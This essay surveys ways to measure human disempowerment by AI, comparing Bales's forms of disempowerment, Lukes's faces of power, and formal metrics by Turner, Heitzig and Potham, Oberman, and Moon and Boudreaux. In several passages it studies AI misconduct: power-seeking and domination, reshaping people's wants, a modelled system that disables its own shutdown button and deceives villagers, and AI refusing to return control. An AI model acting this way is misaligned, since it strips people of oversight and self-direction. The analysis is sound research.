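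A modern community has fewer places to go. It would be safest if it needed nothing from outside, but it will probably want medicine, and then perhaps an AI system to diagnose illness. To avoid depending on a foreign company's servers or values, it could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the chips would still come from a narrow supply chain, and that someone would have to decide whose values to put into the adapted model.

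The community also depends on restraint by others. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean have kept their independence partly because Indian law forbids outsiders to approach, and they had no say in that law. A self-governing community could last for centuries on such terms, or it could end as soon as someone found a valuable resource, such as lithium, under its land.

### Whether divergence is a passing stage

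Those who expect losses to move together can accept that each of the three futures could exist for a time. They expect the prosperous to lose their payments eventually, the voters' elections to become meaningless and the community to sell its land, because losses in different domains reinforce one another. Weber's remark about property and honour suggests the same pattern, as does the merging of economic and political power after the Middle Ages.

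Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make this reply using Mann's own categories. They accept that his four sources were "partially independent" in the past, and think this independence allowed societies to recover. When rich elites captured the government, ideological movements and the threat of unrest could restore the balance. When states built up their armies and police, they still needed their subjects' work. They argue that AI can weaken citizens in all four at once, leaving them no source they could use to restore the others.

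This is a good answer to anyone who treats Mann's history as a guarantee, because sources of power that developed independently can still be lost to a common cause. But the evidence that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give suggests that the losses are less simultaneous than they conclude. They trace the displacement of labour back to the 1980s, cite recent studies of AI persuasion, and describe autonomous weapons as still largely in development. If those descriptions are right, people could lose much of their economic leverage decades before armies stop needing them.

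A stage that long matters even if it ends. Someone who is 25 when a thirty-year divergence begins will be 55 when it ends, and will have spent most of a working life either comfortable with little political say or poor but self-governing. Most people would care which of these lives they had, even if both led to the same outcome.

The stage also matters to people who care mainly about where it leads, because people can use whatever control they still have to recover the rest. That remaining control differs in each future. The prosperous have money but need political leverage, so they might fund opposition movements or buy shares in the companies that the state taxes. The poor community has working institutions but needs resources that nobody can withdraw. The voters need independent sources of information and can order their government to buy AI from several competing developers, but only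 while officials still obey election results.

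## Different kinds of loss within a single domain

Households in the imagined country have more money than they did on wages, but they depend on the government for it. If we give them 8 out of 10 for economic control, we overlook their dependence, and if we give them 3, we overlook their money. The problem of combining unlike things therefore arises within a single domain, before anyone tries to add economics to politics.

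### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three things that people might lose if AI systems seized power. People could also suffer these losses through the slow erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Bales starts from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over her team because she decides how they train and who plays where. But the players have agreed to this, and she uses her position to improve their skills and careers, so she does not disempower them. Bales reserves *domination* for illegitimate power-over. He mostly leaves open what makes power-over illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests.

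On this definition, a government can dominate people without interfering with them. A government that could stop every household's payments tomorrow has power over those households, even if it has always paid on time.

Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes oneself. Bales focuses mainly on people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. He calls the loss of this capacity *incapacitation*.

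*Disenfranchisement* happens to humanity as a whole, when humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It does not depend on how many humans have influence. If a dictator used AI to rule the world, he would dominate almost everyone, but Bales would not call humanity disenfranchised, because a human would still be making the decisions.

All three losses could occur within the economy. A company run by AI might pay its workers well but have the power to ruin any of them. A farmer might no longer be able to afford water. And people in general might have no say in what the economy produces. If each of the four domains needed three scores, a profile would have twelve. If those scores were independent, dominance would rank only one pair of profiles in 2,048, compared with one in eight for four scores. Real scores would surely not be independent, but splitting each domain's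 score would still tend to leave more pairs unranked.

### Why AI's gain need not be people's loss

Some kinds of power can grow without anyone losing power. A researcher who grows rich by curing a cancer can do more with her life, and so can the patients who recover, so her gain in power-to (the ability to do things) is not anyone's loss. Domination is different, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. Bales says that power has a "dual nature" when one party's gain is always another's loss. The argument that if AI systems gain power, someone else must lose it, probably us, assumes that all power is like this.

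People who expect AI systems to seek power usually reason that money, technology and the like are useful for almost any goal. That is a claim about power-to. The tempting argument therefore has this form:

1. Whenever one party gains power over others, those others lose power.
2. AI systems will gain the power to bring about outcomes.
3. Therefore, humans will lose power.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "power" means something different in each premise. The first premise is also too broad. Bales writes that power-over has a dual nature, but the coach in his example has power over her players without disempowering them. Only illegitimate power-over clearly disempowers the people subject to it. Someone who shows that AI systems will direct people's work must still show that the systems will do so illegitimately.

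Either of two added steps could repair the argument. AI systems might use their resources to gain power over people, either to exploit their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. They might also harm people without controlling them. For example, a system that buys up the ore that is easiest to reach leaves less for others, although a new mining technology can increase everyone's supply of a metal. Both steps depend on facts about future AI systems and the world around them, which cannot be derived from the meaning of "power".

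Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum". The term could mean that one side gains what the other loses, which raises the question of whether the same thing changes hands. It could also mean that gains and losses add up to zero, which requires a common measure for both. Suppose a company fills a valley with data centres and 200 farming families have to leave. The company has gained computing power and the families have lost their land. We can't say whether the total is zero without deciding how much computing power a farm is worth.

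He can avoid this problem because he only needs to show that someone loses. Anyone who wants to measure human disempowerment as a single number faces a version of it. They need a common measure for the different things that people lose, such as a secure livelihood and freedom from an employer's arbitrary power, though they do not need to measure what the company gained.

### One loss without another

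Whether these losses occur together depends partly on AI systems' goals. Bales contrasts narrowly scoped goals, such as advising on a particular stock trade within the next minute, with broadly scoped ones, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on when or how.

An AI system with a narrow goal might grow rich and hire people. Well-paid jobs could give these people more options in life, and the system would have little reason to care about the direction of civilisation. Whether it dominates its employees is harder to say. The philosopher Amy Allen suggests asking whether the powerful party acts for the other's benefit, and whether the other in fact benefits. A system that pays good wages to pursue its own goals fails the first test but may pass the second. Bales prefers the first test, so he would call this domination, though he allows that the benefits might outweigh the harm.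 People who agreed on all the facts about the employees' lives could therefore still disagree about whether the employees had lost anything.

When an AI system has a broad goal, the losses are more likely to occur together. A system that always prefers more money, for example, has a reason to extract as much work as it can, suppress even minor interference, and direct civilisation's resources towards its goal for as long as possible.

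People could suffer incapacitation without domination if AI systems took land and energy for their own use but never told people what to do. A single system with modest needs would probably do little harm, but Bales compares many such systems to a plague of locusts, which can strip an area of its vegetation although each insect eats very little.

His example of disenfranchisement alone is more exotic. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources and build a flourishing society, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because humans have weapons that would make an attack too damaging for them. Humans run their own affairs but have no say in most of what civilisation does.

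Some would deny that these humans are disempowered. Bales leaves the question partly open, because he thinks it is more reasonable to call their situation disempowerment if it is undesirable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure disempowerment before judging how bad it is, because that judgment would already have affected the measurement.

Domination and incapacitation could also move in opposite directions as AI improves. A system has a reason to dominate people only if it is strong enough to control them but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone". A system too strong for this zone might no longer need people and so stop giving them orders. But if its goals were broad, it might keep taking their resources, so domination would fall while incapacitation rose.

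### A larger amount and a smaller share

The same loss can also look different depending on whether we measure an amount or a share. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people stay wealthy but have less and less influence over the economy as a whole. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, although the economy is rich.

Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 1,000 while household income doubles from 60 to 120. People then direct twice as much output as before, but their share of it has fallen from 60% to 12%.

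Which figure matters more depends on what people want to buy. If farms can grow more food at the same price, people with 120 units can buy twice as much as before. Land is different because its supply is fixed. Suppose there are 100 plots, and everyone, including companies run by AI, spends the same proportion of their output on land. People's holdings would then fall by four-fifths, from 60 plots to 12, even though they could buy twice as much food.

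Relative disempowerment can cause absolute disempowerment when people need something scarce. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until some necessities become unaffordable. They add that other goods, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might be abundant at the same time. Even people in absolute poverty could then have more of some things than anyone has today.

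Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as their example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, share cultural knowledge more widely and strengthen connections between tribes. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they are marginal within the states that surround them. Kulveit and colleagues think human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside a much larger culture made by AI.

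The comparison illustrates well how a culture can flourish and have little influence. But it doesn't show that relative loss can happen without absolute loss, because these peoples also lost land, languages and a great many lives. A description that began with today's art and digital archives would leave out most of those losses.

For states, the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment changes meaning, and "relative" mostly means "less severe". Relative disempowerment is now a future with less crime and better public services, in which citizens can no longer meaningfully influence the government. In the absolute version, the state may treat people as a threat, and its laws may be too complex for them to understand. But the loss of influence in the relative version is also absolute, because citizens have lost it regardless of how much influence machines have.

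Relative disempowerment need not be a milder stage on the way to absolute disempowerment. In the economy, at least, the share of output that people direct and the amount they direct can move in opposite directions. If the country with an output of 1,000 gave up its AI systems and returned to its old economy, people's share would rise from 12% to 60%, but the amount they directed would fall by half.

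### Decisions, agendas and wants

Political scientists met a similar difficulty when they tried to measure who had power in a city. In a 1961 study, Robert Dahl examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, about urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. He recorded who got their proposals adopted and who defeated the proposals of others. He judged the participants with the largest share of these successes to be the most influential.

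*Power: A Radical View* (Lukes, 2021), first published in 1974, describes what this method can miss. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already objected that people also exercise power when they stop an issue from reaching a decision. Suppose residents and property developers clash over ten of the residents' proposals, and the council passes six and rejects four. The next year, an AI system screens proposals for the council and removes the four that would have failed. The residents win all six remaining votes. By Dahl's method, their success rate has risen from 60% to 100%, although they have gained nothing and can no longer even argue for the other four.

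Lukes adds that the powerful can prevent people from having grievances "by shaping their perceptions, cognitions and preferences". If the developers' publicity convinces residents that they never wanted a park, nobody will propose one, and a researcher would find no defeated or excluded proposals.

Writers often call decisions, agendas and wants the three faces of power. They are places to look for power and have no units, although Lukes calls them dimensions. All three can appear within politics alone, and the council example shows that an improvement in one can come from a loss in another.

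Wants are the hardest of these to study. Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's approach, objected that an analyst who claims to know people's "real" interests can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree, so no evidence could prove the analyst wrong. Lukes replies that his view does lead to testable hypotheses.

Any such test has to rule out other reasons for people's silence. Lukes discusses Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people might put up with domination: they may get enough in return, find resistance too hard or risky, resist in secret, or fail to see where their interests lie. Any of these could explain a lack of protest in the imagined country. If protests began as soon as the payments fell, that would suggest the money had bought people's consent. If protests began when the police withdrew, fear would be a better explanation. Lukes thinks several reasons usually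 operate together, so a researcher might find evidence for all of them.

He later criticised his own book for treating each person's interests as a single unit. The same citizen can gain as a consumer and lose as a voter, and may not know which matters more to her. He also acknowledged that domination is only one kind of power, and that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, much as the coach does.

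### Whether epistemic loss is a special case

Someone who loses money or a vote can usually notice and object. But if AI changes what people believe and want, it may also change how they judge every other loss.

Weights, which set how much each score counts, make this more precise. Suppose people in the imagined country originally cared twice as much about political control as about economic control. When their economic score rose from 5 to 8 and their political score fell from 6 to 3, their weighted average fell from 5.7 to 4.7. Now suppose the AI systems that supply their news persuade them to reverse these priorities. Under the new weights, the same changes in score raise the average from 5.3 to 6.3. Unlike a loss of income or influence, which would change one of the scores, the persuasion changes only the weights, and so turns the measured loss into a gain.

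The argument is stronger for wants than for beliefs. If a bank's chatbot convinces a customer that her savings are safe after the bank has lost them, an auditor can still discover that the money is gone. Her false belief may stop her from acting in time, but it doesn't change how much she has lost. Researchers can likewise check chatbots' claims against known facts, but no auditor can check what she ought to want. Kulveit and colleagues similarly mention that disempowerment is hard to measure because many social systems have no external reference point to compare them with.

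Other losses can change people's wants too. Someone who has been poor for years may stop hoping for things she can't afford, and voters who always lose may stop caring about politics. Culture probably has the largest effect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western view of freedom and individuality as central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They still think researchers can study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. But any argument that epistemic loss is special because it changes wants also applies to cultural loss.

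These changes also fall outside the three forms of disempowerment. Bales writes that AI systems could shape civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs, but he doesn't count this as disenfranchisement because humans would still be making the decisions. The voters whose beliefs are formed by AI could therefore keep their influence over civilisation by his definition, even if they only ever used it as the AI systems had led them to.

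*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) formally models an AI system that can only offer advice. In each round, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance is the probability that they follow the advice, and the system's messages can increase it. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, she still wants to go to the same places but can't find the way alone.

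In one numerical version, each message designed to build reliance closes a tenth of the gap between the person's current reliance and total reliance. Starting from nothing, reliance reaches 10% after one message and 19% after two. The person can then be sure of carrying out their own choice in only 81% of rounds. If the system always recommends what they would have chosen, they lose nothing in practice, but they would have no protection if it stopped.

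Oberman matches reliance to Dahl's idea of power, and the shrinking guarantee to control of the agenda. The second match is loose, because Bachrach and Baratz were concerned with issues that never come up for discussion, whereas the person in the model keeps every option but becomes less likely to act on their own choice. Both also depend on how much the person relies on the system. If the system can recommend anything the person might have done, greater reliance can never reduce its power or improve what the person can guarantee. This follows from how Oberman built the model, so it is not evidence that the two faces of power move together in real life.

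He calls the single reliance number a caricature, because people trust advice more in some areas than in others. He also accepts that some people's power cannot be ranked without a further standard, for example when comparing someone wealthy but housebound with someone poor but mobile. He then derives a single index by judging outcomes according to the person's original goals.

Oberman leaves the shaping of people's goals for future work. It would be hard to add because he measures a person's losses against their goals, so a change in the goals would also change the standard. Permanently using the person's original goals as the standard would detect manipulation, but it would also treat many ordinary changes of mind as losses.

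Lukes cites John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, whose upbringing taught many of them to see their subjection as natural. Suppose an AI tutor had led one of these women to want a profession, and she gave up the domestic life she had hoped for. Judged by her original goals, she would seem to have lost control of her life. But if we judged her only by her new goals, we would have to approve of any manipulation that succeeded. Records of her goals before and after could show that the tutor had changed them, but someone would still have to decide which goals to judge her by.

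## Formal definitions that yield a single number

Weighing an income against a vote is hard only because we score them separately. Another approach is to take people's whole situation and work out how much they could achieve of what they might want. Money, votes and knowledge all affect the result because each helps people reach some goals, but nobody has to score each one and add up the scores.

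### POWER, an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power in order to study whether AI systems that learn from rewards would tend to seek it. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each possible state of the world. For each goal, they calculate how well an agent could do from its present state if it always chose the best action. Their measure, POWER, is the average of these results over many possible goals, adjusted so that the agent gets no credit for the state it is already in.

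Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, it takes the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be in the dead-end state, the agent stuck there has as much POWER as any agent could. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and respond by swapping the labels on the states. If one situation offers a copy of everything another does, under different labels, plus something more, it has at least as much POWER for most ways of assigning rewards. A choice among three jobs therefore usually gives at least as much POWER as a choice between two, even if the two sets have no jobs in common.

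The argument works because it treats all states as interchangeable. In the imagined country, swapping the labels on states might turn the ability to remove a government into the ability to take a second holiday. Anyone who thinks removing governments matters more would reject the swap and would not care what holds for "most" assignments.

Oberman ranks situations without averaging over goals. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if it lets them bring about every future they could bring about in the other, so they can do at least as well whatever they want. Like dominance, this ranking is partial. Any measure that never falls when a person gains options, such as POWER, must agree with it. But these measures can differ on pairs that the ranking leaves out, such as the imagined country before and after automation. So the choice of measure partly determines which date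 gets the higher score.

### A formula for the power of a population

Heitzig and Potham start with one goal of one person, such as owning a house. They estimate the person's chance of reaching it, given how the person, other people and the AI system are likely to behave, and reduce that chance the longer the goal takes to reach. The result is a number, C. If each year of delay multiplies the chance by 0.9, C is 0.81 for a person who is certain to get a house in two years.

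They then combine all the goals that the person might have into one figure for individual power, I:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

The unit is the bit. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, and each doubling of the number of goals adds another. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal gives more weight to reliable options. For example, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, the person has a chance of 1/2 at each of four goals. The squares add up to 1, which gives 0 bits. The axioms allow any exponent greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

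The third formula combines the power of different people into a total, P:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

I₁ and I₂ belong to different people, and ξ sets how much inequality matters. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged (P4, the axiom of disempowerment focus). Moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total (P6, the axiom of inequality aversion). The table applies the formula to two people, with ξ = 1.

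| Anna's power | Ben's power | Total, P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 2 bits | −0.32 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | −0.001 |

Heitzig and Potham interpret negative totals as bits of disempowerment. If one of two people loses their last bit of power, no gain for the other, however large, brings the total back to 0. This makes it harder for a small elite's gains to offset everyone else's losses than it would be in an ordinary average.

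This protection is limited, because with ξ at 1, two other people could offset Anna's loss if each went from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one person's last bit against any gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham concede that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

The total also behaves oddly when the population changes. Each new person who is not all-powerful adds a positive term inside the logarithm, which lowers the total. A country that doubles in size while the distribution of power stays the same loses exactly one bit. Taking an average inside the logarithm would remove this effect, but adding an all-powerful person would then raise the total, contrary to P4. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, but using P to track one country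 over a century would already raise them.

The last two formulas extend the total over time and over uncertain futures. If P₀ is the total this year and P₁ the total next year, one possible future has the value

T = −log₂(2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)

Later years count for less because γ is below 1, and η sets how much years of low power reduce the result. Heitzig and Potham calculate the long-term figure, L, by raising the sum inside the logarithm to the power ρ, averaging it over all possible futures, and taking minus the logarithm again. With ρ above zero, a gamble between good and bad futures scores worse than a guaranteed future in between.

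The axioms leave some choices open. For time, they allow a formula that adds up power across years, one that favours concentrating it in a few years, and one that favours spreading it out. Heitzig and Potham choose the last because they want AI systems to even out people's power over time. They also call their formula for C a pragmatic choice, and somebody still has to set ξ, η, γ and ρ. Because the proofs start from value judgments, people who make different judgments will get different numbers.

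### Totals that do not divide into domains

None of these formulas refers to the economy or politics. A further axiom, P8, on additivity, comes closest. If a person's situation splits into two independent parts, and each goal combines a goal from one part with a goal from the other, then the person's total power is the sum of their power in the two parts.

Suppose a woman can afford any one of four houses, and her vote will decide which of two parties runs the town. If neither choice affects the other, she has 2 bits of economic power and 1 bit of political power. She can bring about eight combinations of house and party, which makes 3 bits in all.

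Now suppose that she can afford three of the houses only with a subsidy that the opposition would abolish. She can still get any of the houses and put either party in office, so her score in each domain is the same as before. But she can bring about only five combinations, which gives her 2.32 bits, 0.68 less than the sum of her two scores. This loss doesn't belong to either domain. If we count politics first, it accounts for 1 bit and the economy adds 1.32, but if we count the economy first, it accounts for 2 bits and politics adds only 0.32.

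Her total is still well defined, but the formula gives no way to divide it. Most real cases will be like this if Kulveit and colleagues are right that economies, states and cultures continually affect one another.

With several people, domain totals don't add up to the overall total, even if the domains are independent. Heitzig and Potham note that their other axioms rule this out. If one of two people has 2 bits in each domain and the other has none, each domain's total is −0.32 when ξ is 1. The overall total is 1 if one person holds the economic power and the other the political power, since each then has 2 bits overall, but it is −0.09 if the same person holds both.

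This example supports using a single number. A profile with one score per domain would be identical in the two cases, even though somebody in one of them has no power at all. To show the difference, the profile would need a separate entry for each person in each domain.

### Goals and their weights

Deciding which goals count requires weighting them again. Suppose people have a 0.90 chance of reaching a typical private goal, such as a comfortable home, and a 0.20 chance of reaching a typical civic goal, such as changing a law. AI then raises the first chance to 0.95 and lowers the second to 0.05.

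| Share of goals that are private | Average chance before | Average chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

People have gained power as measured by the first list of goals and lost it as measured by the second. The result switches between gain and loss at the point where private goals make up 75% of the list.

Heitzig and Potham's formula counts every goal equally, so a domain's weight depends on how many goals it contributes. They require only that every possible state of the world satisfies at least one goal on the list. A list with forty goals about kinds of kitchen and one about a change of government could meet that requirement. They also offer a version without a separate list of goals, but whoever builds the model would still have to divide the world into states, with more detail in some places than in others. They name both the level of detail and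 the choice of goals as possible sources of error.

Squaring the chances tilts the result further towards private goals. With equal numbers of private and civic goals, the average of the squares rises from 0.425 to about 0.453, so the formula shows a gain where the plain average shows a loss. The formula shows a loss only if private goals make up less than about 29% of the list. Because it rewards reliability, making a likely goal almost certain counts for more than keeping an unlikely one possible. So although the formula favours the weakest people, it gives little weight to the goals they are least likely to achieve. This matters for disempowerment because an ordinary citizen's chance of changing a law was never high, and losing that chance would barely change the result.

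Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could learn which goals people are likely to have and weight them accordingly. This would replace the researcher's list with something closer to people's own priorities. But if citizens had given up on politics, the system would give little weight to the political power they had lost.

### Buttons without labels

People may also have options that they don't know how to use. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do. This person isn't particularly empowered. The post recommends trying POWER as a measure, but uses the example to warn against making it the goal of an AI system.

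POWER in its basic form is open to this objection because it assumes that the agent always presses the best button. "Empowerment", an older measure from information theory, has the same weakness. It measures how far a person's actions can determine what happens next, and a button determines what happens whether or not it has a label. Similarly, a commenter on the post argues that a programming language for sound waves can produce any sound but doesn't empower a composer the way a piano does.

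Heitzig and Potham have a good reply, because C depends on what people would do. Suppose the remote control has eight buttons, each of which would satisfy a different goal, and leaving things as they are is a ninth goal. If we ignore delay, a person who knows the buttons can reach all nine, which gives 3.17 bits. A person who has to press at random has a 1/8 chance of reaching each of the eight new goals. The squares of those chances add only 1/8 to the 1 for leaving things as they are, which gives a total of 0.17 bits. The total without the remote control would be 0, so the unlabelled buttons add almost nothing. For a similar reason, Heitzig and Potham calculate that an AI system using their formula would limit the number of options it offered to people who make mistakes.

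The reply depends on an accurate model of what people understand. If the model wrongly assumes that they know the buttons, the formula still gives 3.17 bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the metric, warns of "wishful thinking", in which flawed training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. The danger is greatest when the same AI system estimates people's power and is meant to increase it.

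Even with an accurate model, the formula can count a deception as a gain in power. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, two villages might share a river peacefully only because the system falsely told each that the other was eager to cooperate. Their total power, as the formula measures it, would rise even though the villagers had lost control over what they believed.

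### Help that people cannot count on

C also depends on how the AI system itself is likely to behave. By the same reasoning, the imagined country's payments would count almost in full as long as the government was nearly certain to continue them, even if it could stop them tomorrow.

Heitzig and Potham apply their formula to a small model in which a person benefits from an AI system's help and might have one button to pause the system and another to destroy it. For most values of the parameters, the system disables the destroy button, because destruction would deprive the person of its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless the person would pause it too often or lose too much by doing so. By the formula, the person has more power without the destroy button. But many would say that people who cannot get rid of an AI system are disempowered, however much it helps them.

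Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting for people's dependence on an AI system by making the system plan as though it might one day start acting at random, or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to leave them able to manage without it.

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can secure no matter what advice the AI system gives, including the worst. He connects this definition to the republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination.

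His disempowerment index starts from what a person could have attained alone, before the system arrived, and subtracts what they can now expect. He splits the difference into parts:

Disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − credit for helpful advice

Suppose a shopkeeper could once have secured 100 on his own, measured by his goals at the time. He then took out a large loan on an AI adviser's recommendation, and from his new position he could secure only 80 alone, so the displacement is 20. He also follows the adviser so often that bad advice could bring him down to 65, so the channel loss is 15. The advice is actually fairly good and he can expect 75, so the credit is 10. The index is 20 + 15 − 10 = 25.

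The parts can be added because they are all measured in the same unit, value by the shopkeeper's original goals. Using his goals avoids the need for a distribution of goals, which Turner and colleagues require and which Oberman regards as a known weak point in theorems about power-seeking. But the weights are only the shopkeeper's, and Oberman's index covers one person's dealings with one adviser. A figure for a whole country would need a further rule for combining people, such as Heitzig and Potham's.

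The sum can also hide risks and causes. If the advice improved until the shopkeeper could expect 105, the index would fall to −5, even though bad advice could still bring him down to 65. If two shopkeepers both scored 25, one because of a loan and the other because of reliance, they would need different help. Oberman shows that a fixed limit on the adviser's influence would bound the channel loss but would not affect past displacement. He therefore still needs the separate parts to compare safeguards.

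Oberman admits that measuring reliance by one number is a simplification, and the index shares it. The shopkeeper might follow 90% of the advice about window displays and 10% of the advice about borrowing. A single figure of 50% would make him look as exposed as someone with the opposite habits, who could lose the shop. The index also holds people's unassisted ability fixed, so it leaves out the skills they lose through lack of practice. A shopkeeper who had forgotten how to do his own accounts would be weaker than his score implied.

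### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) examine who can settle a decision, leaving goals aside. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make choices. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle a choice, and minimal if removing any one member would end that ability.

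Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are human. They write that AI could change these figures by causing humans to lose their places in decisions (which they call disenfranchisement), by gaining places of its own, or by controlling the agenda through shaping which options reach the humans who decide.

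A five-person council that decides by majority can illustrate each mechanism. Any three members can carry a vote, so the council has ten minimal coalitions.

| Council | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | All human |
| Two humans leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 2 | All human |
| AI systems replace two humans | 10 | 3 | One all human, nine mixed |
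| Five humans, but an AI system must approve each proposal first | 10 | 4 | All include the AI system |

No single column ranks these councils by how much power humans have lost. The minimal coalitions shrink when humans leave and grow when an AI system can block proposals, although humans lose power in both cases. When AI systems take over two seats, only the composition changes.

The last row also depends on somebody knowing about the AI system's role. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible. Researchers who looked only at decisions, as Dahl did, would see five humans and record no change.

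Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions AI systems handle. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is reading them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes a test that could help tell these apart. Researchers would send reviewers some decisions that they ought to reject and count how many the reviewers approved.

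The coalition model measures influence over collective decisions, so it leaves out what people can do by themselves. Boudreaux says that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations. A count of decisive coalitions would not include this growth. What the model measures is therefore closer to Bales's disenfranchisement than to disempowerment as a whole.

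Moon and Boudreaux argue that their metrics make it possible to compare the erosion of agency across domains. We can apply the same count to a hospital board and a parliament, but we can't tell from it whether losing two seats matters equally in both. Their policy proposal sets minimum levels of human participation according to what each domain requires for legitimacy and reversibility, which amounts to a profile across domains rather than a single number.

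### The end state and the distance to it

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They say researchers can use this state as a target to monitor how far a society is from the point of irreversibility. If they are right, that distance would be a natural single number for disempowerment.

Taken literally, though, the condition also covers groups in which nobody has lost power. If a jury can convict or acquit only when all twelve jurors agree, the full jury is the single minimal coalition for both verdicts, and every juror has a veto. We would have to look at the coalition's size and composition to tell such a jury from a dictator or from the group of AI systems Boudreaux has in mind when he describes the end state.

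An exact definition of the end state isn't enough to measure how close a country is to it. Checkmate is exactly defined, but counting the pieces on the board doesn't show how many moves away it is. Suppose one country has two minimal coalitions of ten people each, while another has a hundred, each with one person and nine AI systems. The first country is closer to the end state if we count coalitions, but the second is closer to AI control if we count the AI systems in each coalition. To say which is closer overall, we would have to weigh one metric against the other.

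We could instead count the fewest changes of membership that would bring each country to the end state. This would be a true distance, but the steps would be very unequal in size. Giving an AI system a seat on a library committee is much easier than giving it one on a supreme court, so a country ten steps away might reach the end state before one five steps away.

The point of no return could also come before the end state. Boudreaux gives several reasons people might be unable to recover control: AI systems might refuse to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once might be too costly. Only the first requires AI systems to be in charge already.

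Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities, one for how much influence people have now and one for the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence. Moon and Boudreaux likewise recommend that organisations separately assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A country might hand most of its decisions to AI but keep training officials who could take them back. Another might delegate far less but let its officials lose the skills needed to make those decisions. The second country would be less disempowered now, but it might find it harder to restore human control.

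## Whether power in one domain can be exchanged for power in another

A traveller with pounds and dollars can add them up because banks exchange one for the other at a published rate. If people could exchange money and political influence in the same way, the exchange rate would give a common unit for both, and nobody would have to decide how much each domain should count.

People in the imagined country gained economic control and lost political control, so whether they lost power overall would depend on the rate at which one could be exchanged for the other.

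The fungibility of power is how easily people can turn one kind of power into another. The more fungible power is, the more reason there is to treat disempowerment as one quantity rather than as a profile with a separate measure for each domain. But some conversions may be irreversible, and even reversible ones may not happen at the stable rate that a common unit requires.

The British army long seemed to meet all of these conditions. Until the government abolished the practice in 1871, a man could buy an officer's commission in the infantry or cavalry and sell it when he retired. He could thus exchange money for command over soldiers, and later exchange that command for money. In the mid-nineteenth century, the official price for a lieutenant-colonel's commission in an ordinary infantry regiment was £4,500. But rich men paid far more than the official price to join fashionable regiments,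 so even here a pound did not buy a fixed amount of command.

Most conversions of power are hard to reverse or have no fixed rate. A politician who uses up her popularity to force through a tax has turned influence into revenue, but she may never be able to use the revenue to regain her popularity. A family can sell its shares to buy a newspaper and later sell the newspaper to buy shares, but the number of votes the newspaper can sway will differ from one election to the next.

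### Energy, money and capital

In *Power*, Bertrand Russell (1938) set out to show that power is fundamental to social science as energy is to physics. Power takes forms such as wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and he thought none of them more basic than the others. Wealth can come from military power or from influence on opinion, and can also produce either. For example, propaganda would be irresistible if it made public opinion almost unanimous, but people with armies or money can use them to spread propaganda.

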